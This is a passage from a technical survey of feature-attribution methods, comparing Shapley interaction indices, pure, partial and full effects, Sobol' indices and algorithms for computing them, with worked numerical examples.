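m(S) + (−1)^(n − |S|) × [ |S| / (n + |S|) ] × (n choose |S|) × sum, over all sets T containing S with |T| > n, of [ (|T| − 1 choose n) / (|T| + n − 1 choose n + |S|) ] × m(T)

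For a single feature at order 2, the coefficient of the four-way interaction is −(1/3) × 2 × (3/10) = −0.2, and −0.2 × 6 = −1.2, as before.

For sets of exactly n features, Faith-Shap can also be written as a weighted sum of discrete derivatives. For {1, 2}, the weights are 0.3 for the empty context, 0.2 each for {3} and {4}, and 0.3 for {3, 4}, so the index is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8. In the multilinear extension, where each feature is present with probability t, Faith-Shap weights a pair's derivative by 6t(1 − t). This weight is largest when half of the features are present, whereas the Shapley-Taylor weight, 2(1 − t), is largest when none are.

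### Why the weights are unique

Tsai and colleagues call an index a Faith-Interaction index if it comes from a fit of this kind. The weights must be positive and finite, except at the empty set and the full set, where they may be infinite, meaning that the fit there is exact. Every such index satisfies linearity. It satisfies symmetry if and only if the weights depend only on the size of a set, and efficiency if and only if the fit is exact at both the empty set and the full set.

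The dummy axiom then determines the weights in between. Suppose there are three features, the first two have a joint effect of 9, and the value function does not depend on the third. Here the formula gives sets of one and two features equal weight, and the order-1 fit is 4.5, 4.5 and 0. If we doubled the weight of the two-feature sets, the fit would be 5, 5 and −1, so the unused feature would get a negative attribution.

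Faith-Shap is provably the only Faith-Interaction index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. At order 1, it equals the Shapley values.

### Faith-Banzhaf

If we drop the exact constraints and give every set the same finite weight, we get the Faith-Banzhaf index. Hammer and Holzman, and later Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, had already solved this version of the problem. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) derives a closed formula for the index in tree models.

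In the four-feature example at order 2, Faith-Banzhaf gives 1.125 to the empty set and 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and −1.5 to the single features. It gives 5.5 to {1, 2} and 1.5 to each other pair. The pairs' values equal their Banzhaf interaction indices, as is always the case for sets of the maximum order. All the values sum to 11.125 instead of 13 because the fit no longer has to match the prediction itself exactly.

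In exchange, Faith-Banzhaf satisfies an axiom that, at order 1, requires the value of two merged features to equal the sum of their separate values. The four-way interaction gives x3 and x4 a Banzhaf value of 0.75 each, and if we treat them as one feature, that feature gets 1.5. Their Shapley values add up to 3, but the merged feature would get only 2, because the 6 would be split among three features instead of four. Tsai and colleagues extend this property to sets of the maximum order and prove that, with at least three features, Faith-Banzhaf is the only Faith-Interaction index that satisfies it along with linearity, symmetry and dummy.

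This is a reasonable trade if we want to approximate the whole value function, but it is awkward for explaining one prediction, where a reader would expect the numbers to add up to 13.

### The three indices on the four-feature example

The three efficient indices give the following attributions:

| Order | Index | x1 | x2 | x3 and x4, each | {1, 2} | Each other pair | Each triple | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
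| 1 | All three | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | n-Shapley | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 6 | 2 | – | – |
| 2 | Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | Faith-Shap | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 5.8 | 1.8 | – | – |
| 3 | n-Shapley | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 3 | – |
| 3 | Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | – |
| 3 | Faith-Shap | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.8 | −1.2 | 3 | – |
| 4 | All three | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

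The indices agree at order 4, the order of the model. The dividends reproduce v(S) exactly for every set, so using them as attributions in the Faith-Shap fit gives zero error. The fit has only one solution, so Faith-Shap must return the dividends, and the same holds for any other positive weights. *TT-FSI* (2026) describes Faith-Shap as recovering v exactly in this case. The other two indices return the dividends by the recovery theorem.

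At lower orders, dividing every Faith-Shap attribution equally among the features in its set gives the Shapley values, as it does for the other two indices. For x3 at order 2, this gives −1.2 + 3 × 1.8/2 = 1.5. This result follows from the axioms the indices share. After the division, the features in an interaction have equal totals by symmetry, features outside it have totals of zero by the dummy axiom, and the totals add up to the value of the interaction by efficiency. At order 2, the indices therefore differ only in how much of a Shapley value they assign to the feature alone and how much to its pairs.

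We can also compare how well the order-2 attributions reproduce the value function:

| Known features | v(S) | n-Shapley | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.2 |
| x1 and x2 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6.4 |
| x1, x2 and x3 | 7 | 8.5 | 10 | 8.8 |
| All four | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Weighted squared error over all sets | | 5.25 | 9.75 | 4.95 |

Faith-Shap has the smallest error by construction. The error of the n-Shapley values is only about 6% larger, while the Shapley-Taylor index has almost twice the error of Faith-Shap, nearly all of it from sets of three features.

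The difference between Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values grows with the number of features in the interaction. For an interaction among u features, the Faith-Shap formula at order 2 gives each single feature −2(u − 2)/(u(u + 1)) times the value of the interaction and each pair 6/(u(u + 1)) times that value. With ten features and an interaction worth 6, the single features get about −8.7 in total and the pairs about 14.7. As we saw earlier, n-Shapley values give −24 and 30, while the Shapley-Taylor index gives 0 and 6. The Faith-Shap totals stay between −2 and 3 times the value of the interaction for any u, but the n-Shapley totals grow without limit as u increases.

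### Two games with eleven players

Tsai and colleagues illustrate their case against the Shapley-Taylor index with a game in which 11 people can work on a task. Each person contributes 1 unit, but the task needs at least two people, and each pair in the group reduces the total by p units because its members may not cooperate. A group of s people therefore produces s − p × s(s − 1)/2 units if s is at least 2, and nothing otherwise. Tsai and colleagues argue that a sensible explanation of order 2 would give each person about 1 and each pair about −p.

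| Index of order 2 | Each person, p = 0.1 | Each pair, p = 0.1 | Each person, p = 0.2 | Each pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 | 0.95 | −0.191 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.113 | 1.08 | −0.213 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| n-Shapley | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The paper lists the Shapley interaction index alongside uncorrected Shapley values. The last row applies the correction that makes the total equal the group's earnings.

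When p = 0.2, all 11 people together earn 0. A person working alone also earns 0, so the Shapley-Taylor index gives each person 0. The pairs must then add up to 0 by efficiency, and each pair gets 0 by symmetry. Every value in the explanation is 0, although a group of five earns 3. Faith-Shap's fitted value for that group is about 2.86.

The Shapley-Taylor index is more accurate in one respect, however. It gives a person working alone the correct value of zero, while Faith-Shap's fitted value is 0.95. The game also suits Faith-Shap unusually well, because the payoff follows a formula of order 2 for every group size except 1. The game itself cannot have order 2, although Tsai and colleagues say it does, because the indices would then agree. The exception at size 1 produces large dividends for larger groups: −3 for any three people, 4 for any four, and −11 for all eleven.

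In their second game, each of 11 family members can run a wind turbine that brings in 3 units. One member acting alone can use a turbine the family already owns, at no cost. If s members take part, where s is at least 2, building the turbines costs a total of s + 2 log(s + 1), so the cost per turbine falls as more members join. We might therefore expect members to reinforce each other, which would make their interactions positive. Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.07, while the Shapley interaction index gives −0.12 and the Shapley-Taylor index −0.29.

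The indices differ in sign because they give different weights to the empty context, in which nobody else takes part. There, one member alone earns 3 but two together earn only 1.8, so the pair's discrete derivative is about −4.2. In every other context it is positive. The weight on the empty context is 1/22 for Faith-Shap, 1/10 for the Shapley interaction index and 2/11 for the Shapley-Taylor index. The last two weights are large enough to make the average negative. None of the three signs is a mistake, but no single one shows that the interaction changes sign between contexts.

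### Does the Shapley-Taylor index neglect lower orders?

Tsai and colleagues mainly object that the Shapley-Taylor index "impoverishes lower-order interactions". For sets below the maximum order, the index uses only the empty context, and the sets of the maximum order cannot adequately represent all the larger interactions it assigns to them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call such an index "top-distributing".

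One argument for the Shapley-Taylor index is that its lower-order terms are the model's actual components, as the formulas in Bordt and von Luxburg's paper show. The main effect of x2 is 1, but Faith-Shap gives −0.2 at order 2 and 1.3 at order 3 because it adds part of the four-way interaction each time. Faith-Shap's single-feature terms also depend on other features. If x4 changes to −1, the attribution of x3 changes from −1.2 to 1.2, so we couldn't plot it as a curve against x3.

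The strength of the complaint depends on the value function. With an interventional value function, v({i}) averages the model's output over realistic values of the other features, so the main effect summarises what the feature does across the whole population, and calling it impoverished seems wrong. The complaint is much stronger when an absent feature is actually missing. If we explain a text classifier by deleting words, v({i}) is the score of a one-word text, and Tsai and colleagues reasonably call the resulting single-word terms trivial. In their game with 11 workers, too, an absent worker contributes nothing rather than an average amount.

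### How much the uniqueness theorem settles

Faith-Shap, the Shapley-Taylor index and n-Shapley values all satisfy the four standard Shapley axioms. Tsai and colleagues present Faith-Shap as the natural extension of Shapley values because it needs only these axioms, but their theorem excludes the other two indices only because it considers indices that come from a weighted fit. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) includes this restriction in its definition of Faith-Shap. *TT-FSI* calls it a "faithfulness axiom", and *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) treats it as an addition to the Shapley axioms, as it does the interaction distribution axiom. Treating the restriction as an addition seems more accurate than saying that Faith-Shap needs only the four axioms.

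The remaining question is whether this fifth requirement is better than its rivals. Tsai and colleagues call the rival axioms "less natural" in their preprint and "possibly stringent" in the abstract of the 2023 journal version. The best argument for faithfulness is that Shapley values already have it. But Shapley values are also averages over orders of arrival, and extending that property to sets leads to the Shapley-Taylor index. The two properties give the same values for single features but different indices for interactions, so the Shapley value alone doesn't determine which property to keep.

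Faith-Shap isn't the only index that solves a least-squares problem, either. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) proved in *KernelSHAP-IQ* that the Shapley interaction indices of pairs also solve one, though it differs from Faith-Shap's. For larger sets, they support the corresponding claim with experiments but don't prove it.

They also object that Faith-Shap's attributions depend directly on the maximum order, which makes explanations of different orders hard to relate. In the four-feature example, x1 gets 5.5, 0.8, 2.3 and 2 as the order rises from 1 to 4. The n-Shapley values of x1 change too, but they are computed from Shapley interaction indices that stay fixed. To get the order-2 approximation of v(S) from the order-1 approximation, we subtract half the index of every pair with exactly one member in S. For S = {1}, this is 5.5 − (6 + 2 + 2)/2 = 0.5. Fumagalli and colleagues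 add that nobody has found an exact expression in discrete derivatives for Faith-Shap's terms below the maximum order, so these terms are harder to interpret than those of the maximum order.

### Choosing an index

If we want to know what a feature or a small set contributes by itself, we should use the Shapley-Taylor index and read only the terms below the maximum order. We can plot these terms or compare them with the components of a GAM.

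Faith-Shap is the better choice for predicting what v would be with some features unknown, using as few numbers as possible. Its terms work like regression coefficients, so we should read them together. For example, the −1.2 for x3 makes sense only alongside the positive terms for x3's pairs. Faith-Banzhaf suits a similar purpose when every set matters equally and a slightly wrong total for the full prediction is acceptable.

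The Shapley interaction index measures how strongly a pair of features interacts on average as the other features are added in random order, which is useful for ranking pairs. The single-feature terms of the n-Shapley values are less useful, because it is hard to say what the value of −1.5 for x3 measures.

Computing more than one index can also be worthwhile. If two of the three efficient indices disagree at order 2, the value function for that prediction must have interactions above order 2. Agreement is weaker evidence that there are none, because in models with many features, higher-order interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

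## How attribution methods differ in the share of interactions they count

Methods that report one number per feature often disagree about the same prediction, partly because they count different amounts of each interaction. In their 2025 paper on functional ANOVA and game theory, Fumagalli and colleagues classify these methods by two choices. One is the value function, which can be baseline, interventional or observational. The other is how much of each interaction to credit to a feature:

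- The pure effect is v({i}) − v(∅), the change when feature i is the first one we learn. It equals the main effect and includes no interactions.
- The partial effect is the Shapley value, which includes an equal share of each interaction.
- The full effect is v(all features) − v(all features except i), the change when feature i is the last one we learn. It includes the whole of every interaction that involves the feature.

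For the four-feature example at (1, 1, 1, 1), these are:

| Feature | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 5.5 | 12 |
| x2 | 1 | 4.5 | 11 |
| x3 and x4, each | 0 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Total | 3 | 13 | 35 |

The pure effects leave out both interactions. The full effects count the pairwise interaction twice and the four-way interaction four times, for a total of 3 + 2 × 4 + 4 × 6 = 35.

Counting a larger share of the interactions can give a smaller attribution. Suppose a feature has no main effect but belongs to a two-feature interaction worth 6 and a three-feature interaction worth −6. Its pure and full effects are both 0, while its partial effect is 6/2 − 6/3 = 1.

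The share of interactions a method counts can also change the sign of an attribution. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a language model's sentiment score for the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect because it lowered the score by itself. Its partial and full effects were positive because they also count its positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable".

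We can also calculate all three effects for groups of features. A joint effect treats the group as one feature, so it includes the members' main effects, while an interaction effect leaves out the effects of smaller groups. For {1, 2}, the joint effects are 7, 9 and 13, and the interaction effects are 4, 6 and 10. The partial interaction effect of 6 is the Shapley interaction index. Fumagalli and colleagues also classify the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap as partial, but the values of these two indices for this pair at order 2 are 5 and 5.8, so the classification is too coarse for choosing between the three indices.

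### Where familiar methods belong

| Absent features | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | ArchAttribute | Baseline SHAP, integrated gradients | Occlusion |
| Interventional | Partial dependence plot | Interventional SHAP | Permutation importance |
| Observational | M plot | Observational SHAP, SAGE | PredDiff, conditional permutation importance |

ArchAttribute starts from the baseline and switches only the chosen features to their actual values. Occlusion starts from the actual input and replaces a feature, or a patch of an image, with its baseline value. PredDiff also removes a feature from the actual input, but averages the prediction over that feature's likely values given the other features. An M plot shows the average prediction among cases with a given feature value.

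SAGE and the two forms of permutation importance describe how features affect a model's error across a population, rather than how they affect a single prediction. SAGE applies Shapley's rule to that error. Its definition uses observational averages, but Fumagalli and colleagues note that its software uses interventional ones.

Pure and full effects are much cheaper to compute than Shapley values because each needs only two values of v.

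Some methods use the gradient instead of removing features. Gradient × input multiplies the derivative for each feature by the feature's distance from the baseline. In the four-feature example with a baseline of zero, it gives x1 an attribution of 2 + 4 + 6 = 12, the same as its full effect, because each term is linear in each of its features. But for 4x1x2³ at (1, 1), it gives x2 an attribution of 12, three times the size of the whole interaction.

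Integrated gradients divides that interaction according to the exponents, giving 1 to x1 and 3 to x2. Baseline SHAP gives each feature 2. Methods in the same cell of the table can therefore disagree even when they use the same baseline.

### Importance across a population

The same idea applies to the variance of the predictions. The components of the four-feature example have variances of 4, 1, 16 and 36, which add up to 57. A feature's first-order Sobol' index is the share of the total variance from its main effect, and its total Sobol' index also includes every interaction that involves it. Shapley effects are Owen's equal shares of the variance, which we calculated earlier.

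| Feature | First-order Sobol' | Shapley effect | Total Sobol' |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 (7%) | 21 (37%) | 56 (98%) |
| x2 | 1 (2%) | 18 (32%) | 53 (93%) |
| x3 and x4, each | 0 (0%) | 9 (16%) | 36 (63%) |
| Sum | 5 (9%) | 57 (100%) | 181 (318%) |

With independent features, a feature's Shapley effect always lies between its first-order and total Sobol' indices. All three include the variance of the feature's main effect. The first-order index adds none of the variance of each interaction involving the feature, the Shapley effect adds a share, and the total index adds all of it. Variances can't be negative, so they can't cancel each other as interaction terms can in a single prediction.

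A feature's first-order index measures how much variance we remove, on average, by learning only that feature, and its total index measures how much remains once we know all the other features. For x3 the two indices are 0 and 36, so a modeller who dropped every feature with a first-order index of zero would lose the largest component of the model.

Permutation importance is closely related to the total index. Suppose the outcome equals the model's prediction plus random noise. Shuffling x3 flips its sign half the time, and each flip moves the prediction by 12. The mean squared error therefore rises by 144/2 = 72, twice the variance of 36 that the total index counts. Fumagalli and colleagues' definition averages the predictions before calculating the error, which gives exactly 36.

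Variance-based and error-based importance can differ when the model is wrong. Suppose the outcome follows 2x1 + x2 + 4x1x2 plus noise, but the model has learned the four-way interaction by mistake. The total index of x3 is still 36, but shuffling x3 does not raise the error, because the spurious term adds the same amount of error before and after the shuffle.

### When the inputs are dependent

Owen and Prieur extended Shapley effects to dependent inputs in 2017. The value of a set S is the variance of E[f | x_S], the average prediction given the features in S. With dependent inputs, the Shapley effect need not lie above the first-order index and below the total index.

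Take f = x1 + x2, where both features are normal with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The total variance is 3. Learning x1 alone removes 2.25 of it, because x1 also helps predict x2. Learning x1 after x2 removes only 0.75. The first-order index (2.25) is now larger than the total index (0.75), and the Shapley effect is their average, 1.5.

The variance dividend of the pair is 3 − 2.25 − 2.25 = −1.5. If the features were independent, the dividend would be the variance of the interaction component, but Fumagalli and colleagues show that dependence adds covariances between components. They found a negative dividend for latitude and longitude in a model of California house prices and interpreted it as redundancy.

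Shapley effects still add up to the total variance when features are dependent, and they are never negative because learning another feature's value cannot reduce the explained variance. However, they can be positive for features the model doesn't use. If f = x1 and the correlation is again 0.5, the Shapley effects are 0.875 for x1 and 0.125 for x2.

Khorrami Chokami and Rabitti (2024), in *An exact game-theoretic variable importance index for generalized additive models*, avoid conditional averages by defining the value of a set of features as the variance of the sum of their shape functions. When feature i joins a set, it adds the variance of its shape function f_i(x_i) and twice the covariance of f_i(x_i) with the shape function of each feature already there. Each other feature comes before i in half of the orders, so averaging over the orders counts each covariance once. The Shapley value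 of feature i is therefore the covariance between f_i(x_i) and the whole prediction.

This formula is fast even with many features. In a simulation with 150 features, four of them relevant, a threshold of 1% of the variance selected exactly those four at all four levels of correlation tested. A threshold of 5% of the variance missed one or two of them. Ordinary significance tests also selected irrelevant features, as expected, since about seven of the 146 should pass a 5% test by chance.

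These shares can be negative when one component offsets the others, and zero for a feature that affects the predictions. For f = 2x1 − x2 with a correlation of 0.5, the shares are 3 and 0, yet dropping x2 changes the predictions by an amount with variance 1, a third of the total. The Shapley effects for this example are 2.625 and 0.375. Khorrami Chokami and Rabitti's suggestion that we can safely drop components with negligible shares therefore needs care when features are correlated.

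### Which requirements a method can meet

Gevaert and Saeys (2024) propose a broader classification of methods, based on the behaviour each method explains (a prediction, a variance or an error), how it removes features, and the weights it uses to combine the results.

Their classification includes methods that remove a feature by retraining the model without it. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) measures how much worse the retrained model performs, which is a full effect. If two useful features are exact copies, LOCO can give both an importance of zero, because the retrained model can use the remaining copy. Training a model on each feature alone gives a pure effect and would rate both copies highly.

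An attribution method satisfies efficiency if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Gevaert and Saeys cite a theorem by Robert Weber that a method which averages what a feature adds to different sets satisfies efficiency for every value function only if its weights come from a probability distribution over the orders in which features arrive. Pure effects would require every feature to arrive first, and full effects would require every feature to arrive last. Only one feature can be first or last in any order, so both methods violate efficiency for some models.

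Another requirement, internal consistency, is the dummy axiom applied to whichever behaviour the method explains. Pure, partial and full effects for single features all meet it because each is an average of what the feature adds to different sets. An arbitrary weighted fit may not meet it, as we saw when one choice of weights gave an unused feature a value of −1.

For groups, Gevaert and Saeys also consider a stricter version, in which any group containing a feature that adds nothing must get zero. A joint effect cannot meet this requirement, because adding an irrelevant feature to a group does not remove the effect of the other members. They do not consider this a fault, because a joint effect is not meant to measure only an interaction.

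Internal consistency depends on how we remove features. Consider the function max(x1, x2) at the input (0, 2). If removal sets a feature to 0, removing x1 never changes the output. If removal sets a feature to 3, removing x1 raises the output from 2 to 3. Gevaert and Saeys use 1 as their contrasting value, but at this input, setting x1 to 1 doesn't change the output either.

Observational attributions can also be internally consistent while crediting features that the model ignores. Gevaert and Saeys therefore state requirements in terms of the model itself, called functional axioms, and give sufficient conditions on the decomposition and the weights for meeting them.

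The share of interactions counted also matters for observational effects. For f = x1 at (1, 1), with a correlation of 0.5, the observational pure, partial and full effects of x2 are 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The full effect of an unused feature is always zero because the other features already determine the model's output. But observational full effects can also be small for features the model does use if the other features predict them well, as in Fumagalli and colleagues' simulation with a correlation of 0.9.

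### Regions where methods agree

When a model has no interactions and its features are independent, its pure, partial and full effects agree, as do its interventional and observational effects. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses this to reduce disagreement between explanations. Its algorithm grows a decision tree that divides the data into regions, choosing each split to minimize the difference between two explanations within the new regions.

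One example is the function 3x1x2 + x3 + 2x4, where x2 and x3 are +1 or −1 and the average of x4 given x3 is x3. Over the whole population, x1 has a pure effect of 0 and a full effect of 3x1x2. If we split on x2, both effects are 3x1 where x2 = 1 and −3x1 where x2 = −1. Splitting on x3 removes the dependence between x3 and x4, so the interventional and observational effects of x4 agree within each region.

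Herbinger and colleagues also connect this disagreement to the Sobol' indices. When features are independent, the average squared differences between each feature's pure and full effects add up to the sum of the total indices minus the sum of the first-order indices, all measured as variances. In the four-feature example, this total is 181 − 5 = 176. Splitting on x2 lowers it to 108, then splitting on x3 lowers it to 72, and splitting on x4 lowers it to 0. These three splits produce eight regions, each containing only two of the 16 possible inputs.

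The explanation has also changed. In the region where x2, x3 and x4 are all 1, the model is 12x1 + 1, so all three kinds of effect now give 12 to x1 and nothing to the other features. They get nothing because we are comparing the case only with others that have the same values of x2, x3 and x4, which answers a narrower question.

Herbinger and colleagues tested the algorithm on hourly bicycle rentals from 2011 and 2012, using boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest. They learned the regions from training data and measured the remaining disagreement on test data. Three levels of splits allow up to eight regions. The ranges below cover the average results for the three models.

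| Explanations compared | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves for individual cases and partial dependence plots | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Permutation importance and pure effects on error | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| M plots and partial dependence plots | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Conditional and ordinary permutation importance | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

In the boosted-tree model, splits on working day and hour separated two patterns. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Herbinger and colleagues say the method works best when effects change abruptly, as they do here. Smooth interactions may require many regions. To limit the number of regions, the algorithm can leave pairwise interactions in place and target only those among three or more features. With this option, it split the bicycle data on working day and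 kept the interaction between hour and temperature in the explanation.

### Matching the effect to the question

Disagreement between a pure, a partial and a full effect does not mean that one of them is wrong. In the earlier lending example, a short credit history and high utilisation together put the applicant's log-odds of default 4 above the reference applicant's. Each factor has these effects:

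| Model | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each factor adds 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both factors are necessary | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Either factor is enough | 4 | 2 | 0 |

An applicant who wants to know what paying down the debt would achieve needs the full effect. The pure effect shows what high utilisation alone would do to the reference applicant. A lender that must divide the increase of 4 between the two reasons needs the partial effect, because only the partial effects add up to 4 under all three models.

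Fumagalli and colleagues turn these distinctions into four questions for users: whether to explain one prediction or the whole model, whether to look at single features, groups or interactions, how to fill in absent features, and how much of the interactions to include. The answers narrow down the choice of method, but users cannot get those answers from the classification.

Even the full effect may not be enough to advise an applicant. If either factor alone is enough to raise the risk, each factor's full effect is zero, although correcting both would remove the whole increase. The joint full effect of 4 shows this, but only if someone calculates it for that pair. Counterfactual explanations identify the smallest set of changes that would lead to approval, but Fumagalli and colleagues leave them outside their framework.

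## Computing and estimating components and interactions

To calculate every component of a prediction directly, we need v(S) for all 2^d sets of features. Each v(S) requires an average over data, unless the absent features come from a single baseline. Bordt and von Luxburg's software package, nshap, evaluates every set and combines the results into n-Shapley values, the Shapley-Taylor index or Faith-Shap. For the commuting data, with 10 features and 133,549 people to average over, one explanation takes 1,024 × 133,549, or about 137 million, model evaluations. With 30 features and only 100 people, it would take about 107 billion.

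Some quantities need far fewer values of v. The dividend of a pair uses only four, so for 30 features we can compute all the main effects and pairwise dividends from 1 + 30 + 435 = 466 sets. Shapley values and the maximum-order terms of the interaction indices need many more because they include a share of every larger interaction. But 4,526 sets would be enough for these too if we knew that the model had no interactions above order 3. Tsai and colleagues likewise note that Faith-Shap takes polynomial rather than exponential time when the order of v is low. For most models we don't know the order in advance, but for a sum of small trees we can read off an upper limit.

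### Decomposing one tree at a time

For any set of features, the dividend of a sum of trees is the sum of the trees' dividends, and a tree's dividend is zero if the set contains a feature the tree doesn't split on. We can therefore decompose each tree separately and add up the results. Hiabu and colleagues give the example of two trees, one splitting on features 1 and 2 and the other on features 3, 4 and 5. Decomposing the model as one function of five features requires 2⁵ − 1 = 31 averages, while decomposing the trees separately requires 3 + 7 = 10, none involving more than three features.

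To average a tree over some of its features, the algorithm starts at the root and does the following at each split:

- If the split uses a known feature, it follows the branch that the case belongs to.
- If the split uses an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way.
- At a leaf, it returns the leaf's value.

In the earlier lending example, a short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Suppose the tree splits on history first and then, for short histories, on utilisation. Half of the applicants have each factor, independently of the other, and we are explaining an applicant with both. If only history is known, the algorithm follows the short branch and averages 0 and 4, which gives 2. If only utilisation is known, it averages the long branch (0) and the short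 branch (4), which also gives 2. It gets 1 with neither known and 4 with both. The constant, the two main effects and the interaction are therefore all 1, as we found by purification.

The branch weights cause a problem when features are correlated. Suppose history and utilisation agree in three cases out of four. Among applicants with a short history, 75% have high utilisation, so the value with only history known rises to 3. The value with only utilisation known stays at 2, because the weights at the root don't depend on utilisation. The algorithm has used an observational average for history and an interventional average for utilisation, and its Shapley values are exact only for the averages these branch weights produce. It gives history 1.75 and utilisation 0.75, although the two features have identical roles in the model and the data, and exact interventional values would be 1.25 each.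 A tree that split on utilisation first would make the same predictions but swap the two attributions.

A faster version goes through each tree once and stores the average for every subset of the tree's features. This works well for shallow trees, but a tree of depth 4 can split on up to 15 features, which have 32,768 subsets. Hiabu and colleagues implement the method in the R package glex, which supports boosted trees and random planted forests, a type of tree ensemble that keeps its components low-dimensional. In their comparison, glex took about as long to calculate pairwise interactions as the TreeSHAP implementation in the xgboost library. Unlike that implementation, glex can also return higher-order interactions. TreeSHAP-IQ, the algorithm in *Beyond TreeSHAP*, instead computes Shapley interaction indices of any order from the trees.

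### Gaussian processes with built-in components

A Gaussian process predicts by comparing a new case with every training case and taking a weighted sum of the similarities. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which the similarity between two cases is a sum with one term for every set of features. Each term is the product of the one-feature similarities in that set and a scale that depends only on the set's size. The one-feature similarities are centred, so the components satisfy the zero-average condition when we draw each feature separately.

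v(S) is the sum of the model's own components for S and its subsets, so computing it requires no averaging over data. A given feature still appears in 2^(d−1) components, but the equal-division formula divides all components of the same order by the same number, so we need only the total of all products of two similarities, the total of all products of three, and so on. Newton's identities give these totals without listing the products. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the products of two add up to 2 + 3 + 6 = 11, which we can also get from the sum and the sum of squares as (6² − 14)/2.

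The computation time grows with the square of the number of features instead of doubling with each new one. A Gaussian process also quantifies uncertainty about its predictions, and Mohammadi and colleagues extend this to the attributions, so each Shapley value has a mean and a variance. The speed depends on the shared scale for each order, so we can't apply the method to an arbitrary trained model.

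### Sampling feature sets

For an arbitrary model, we can evaluate a random selection of feature sets. Faith-Shap is convenient for this because it is already a regression. Tsai and colleagues estimated it for film reviews of 15 words, scored by the language model BERT:

1. Draw sets of words at random, using the weights in the Faith-Shap fit as probabilities.
2. For each set, delete all the other words and record the model's score.
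3. Find the attributions of words and pairs that best reproduce these scores, while matching the scores of the empty text and the full review exactly.

A review of this length has 32,768 sets of words but only 15 + 105 = 120 attributions at order 2. In the comparison, a penalty on the size of the attributions also pushed small ones towards zero. For the other two indices, they averaged discrete derivatives over random orders of the features. They then counted the evaluations of v each method needed before the average squared error of the pairwise terms fell below 0.001, using the full calculation over all sets as the reference:

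| Index | Film reviews, 15 words | Bank marketing data, 17 features |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction | 3,960 | 10,422 |

The estimation methods differ too, so these results don't show that Faith-Shap is inherently easier to estimate. The penalty helps when few interactions matter. *KernelSHAP-IQ* shows that the Shapley interaction index for pairs also solves a least-squares problem, so a fairer comparison would use regression for both indices. The count also covers only pairwise terms. Below the maximum order, the Shapley-Taylor index consists of dividends, which take little compute to calculate exactly.

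The compute needed for each evaluation of v matters as much as the number of evaluations. Deleting words takes one model run per set, so 887 evaluations take 887 runs. If absent features instead take values from 100 background cases, 887 evaluations take 88,700 runs.

The algorithm in *SHAP-IQ* works for any index that is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, and it uses each sampled set to update all the interaction estimates at once. The Python package shapiq includes this algorithm along with KernelSHAP-IQ and TreeSHAP-IQ.

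### Long inputs with few important interactions

A text of 500 words has 124,750 pairs of words and more than 20 million triples, too many to list in an explanation. We can estimate their interactions only by assuming that most are negligible. SPEX, an algorithm for language models, searches for the few that matter. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) adds the assumption that a large interaction usually comes with interactions among smaller subsets of the same features.

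ProxySPEX masks random parts of the input and records the language model's output each time. It then fits boosted trees that predict this output from which parts were present. The trees are a stand-in for the language model that takes less compute to run, and ProxySPEX extracts the important interactions from them. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* also uses a stand-in model, and gives formulas for computing standard interaction indices from trees.

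Trees are good at finding interactions that also show up in smaller sets of features. The four-way interaction in our four-feature example shows up this way at (1, 1, 1, 1), even though x3 has no main effect. If each feature is present half the time, the other three are all present in one case out of eight, so including x3 raises the average of v by 6/8 = 0.75. A tree can find that difference with its first split. It would have much more trouble if v depended on whether an odd or even number of features were present, because then no single split would improve the prediction.

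On four datasets with many features, ProxySPEX reconstructed the language models' outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that score only single features. It used about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. The features it selected influenced the output over 20% more than those the single-feature methods selected. These are relative improvements, so they don't measure how much of the output the extracted interactions leave unexplained.

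Butler also applies the method to features other than words. In one case the features are training images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and the interactions show which images jointly affect a prediction. In another they are attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Accounting for interactions allowed more heads to be removed from a question-answering model than single-feature attributions did.

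### Learning the components once

All of the sampling methods start again for each prediction. If we have thousands of predictions to explain, it may be cheaper to learn the component functions and reuse them. Gevaert and Saeys do this in PDD-SHAP, using a background sample of 100 cases:

1. Average the model's output over the sample to get the constant.
2. For one feature, take its value from each background case in turn and average the model's output over the other features. Subtract the constant, then train a small regression tree to predict the result from that feature.
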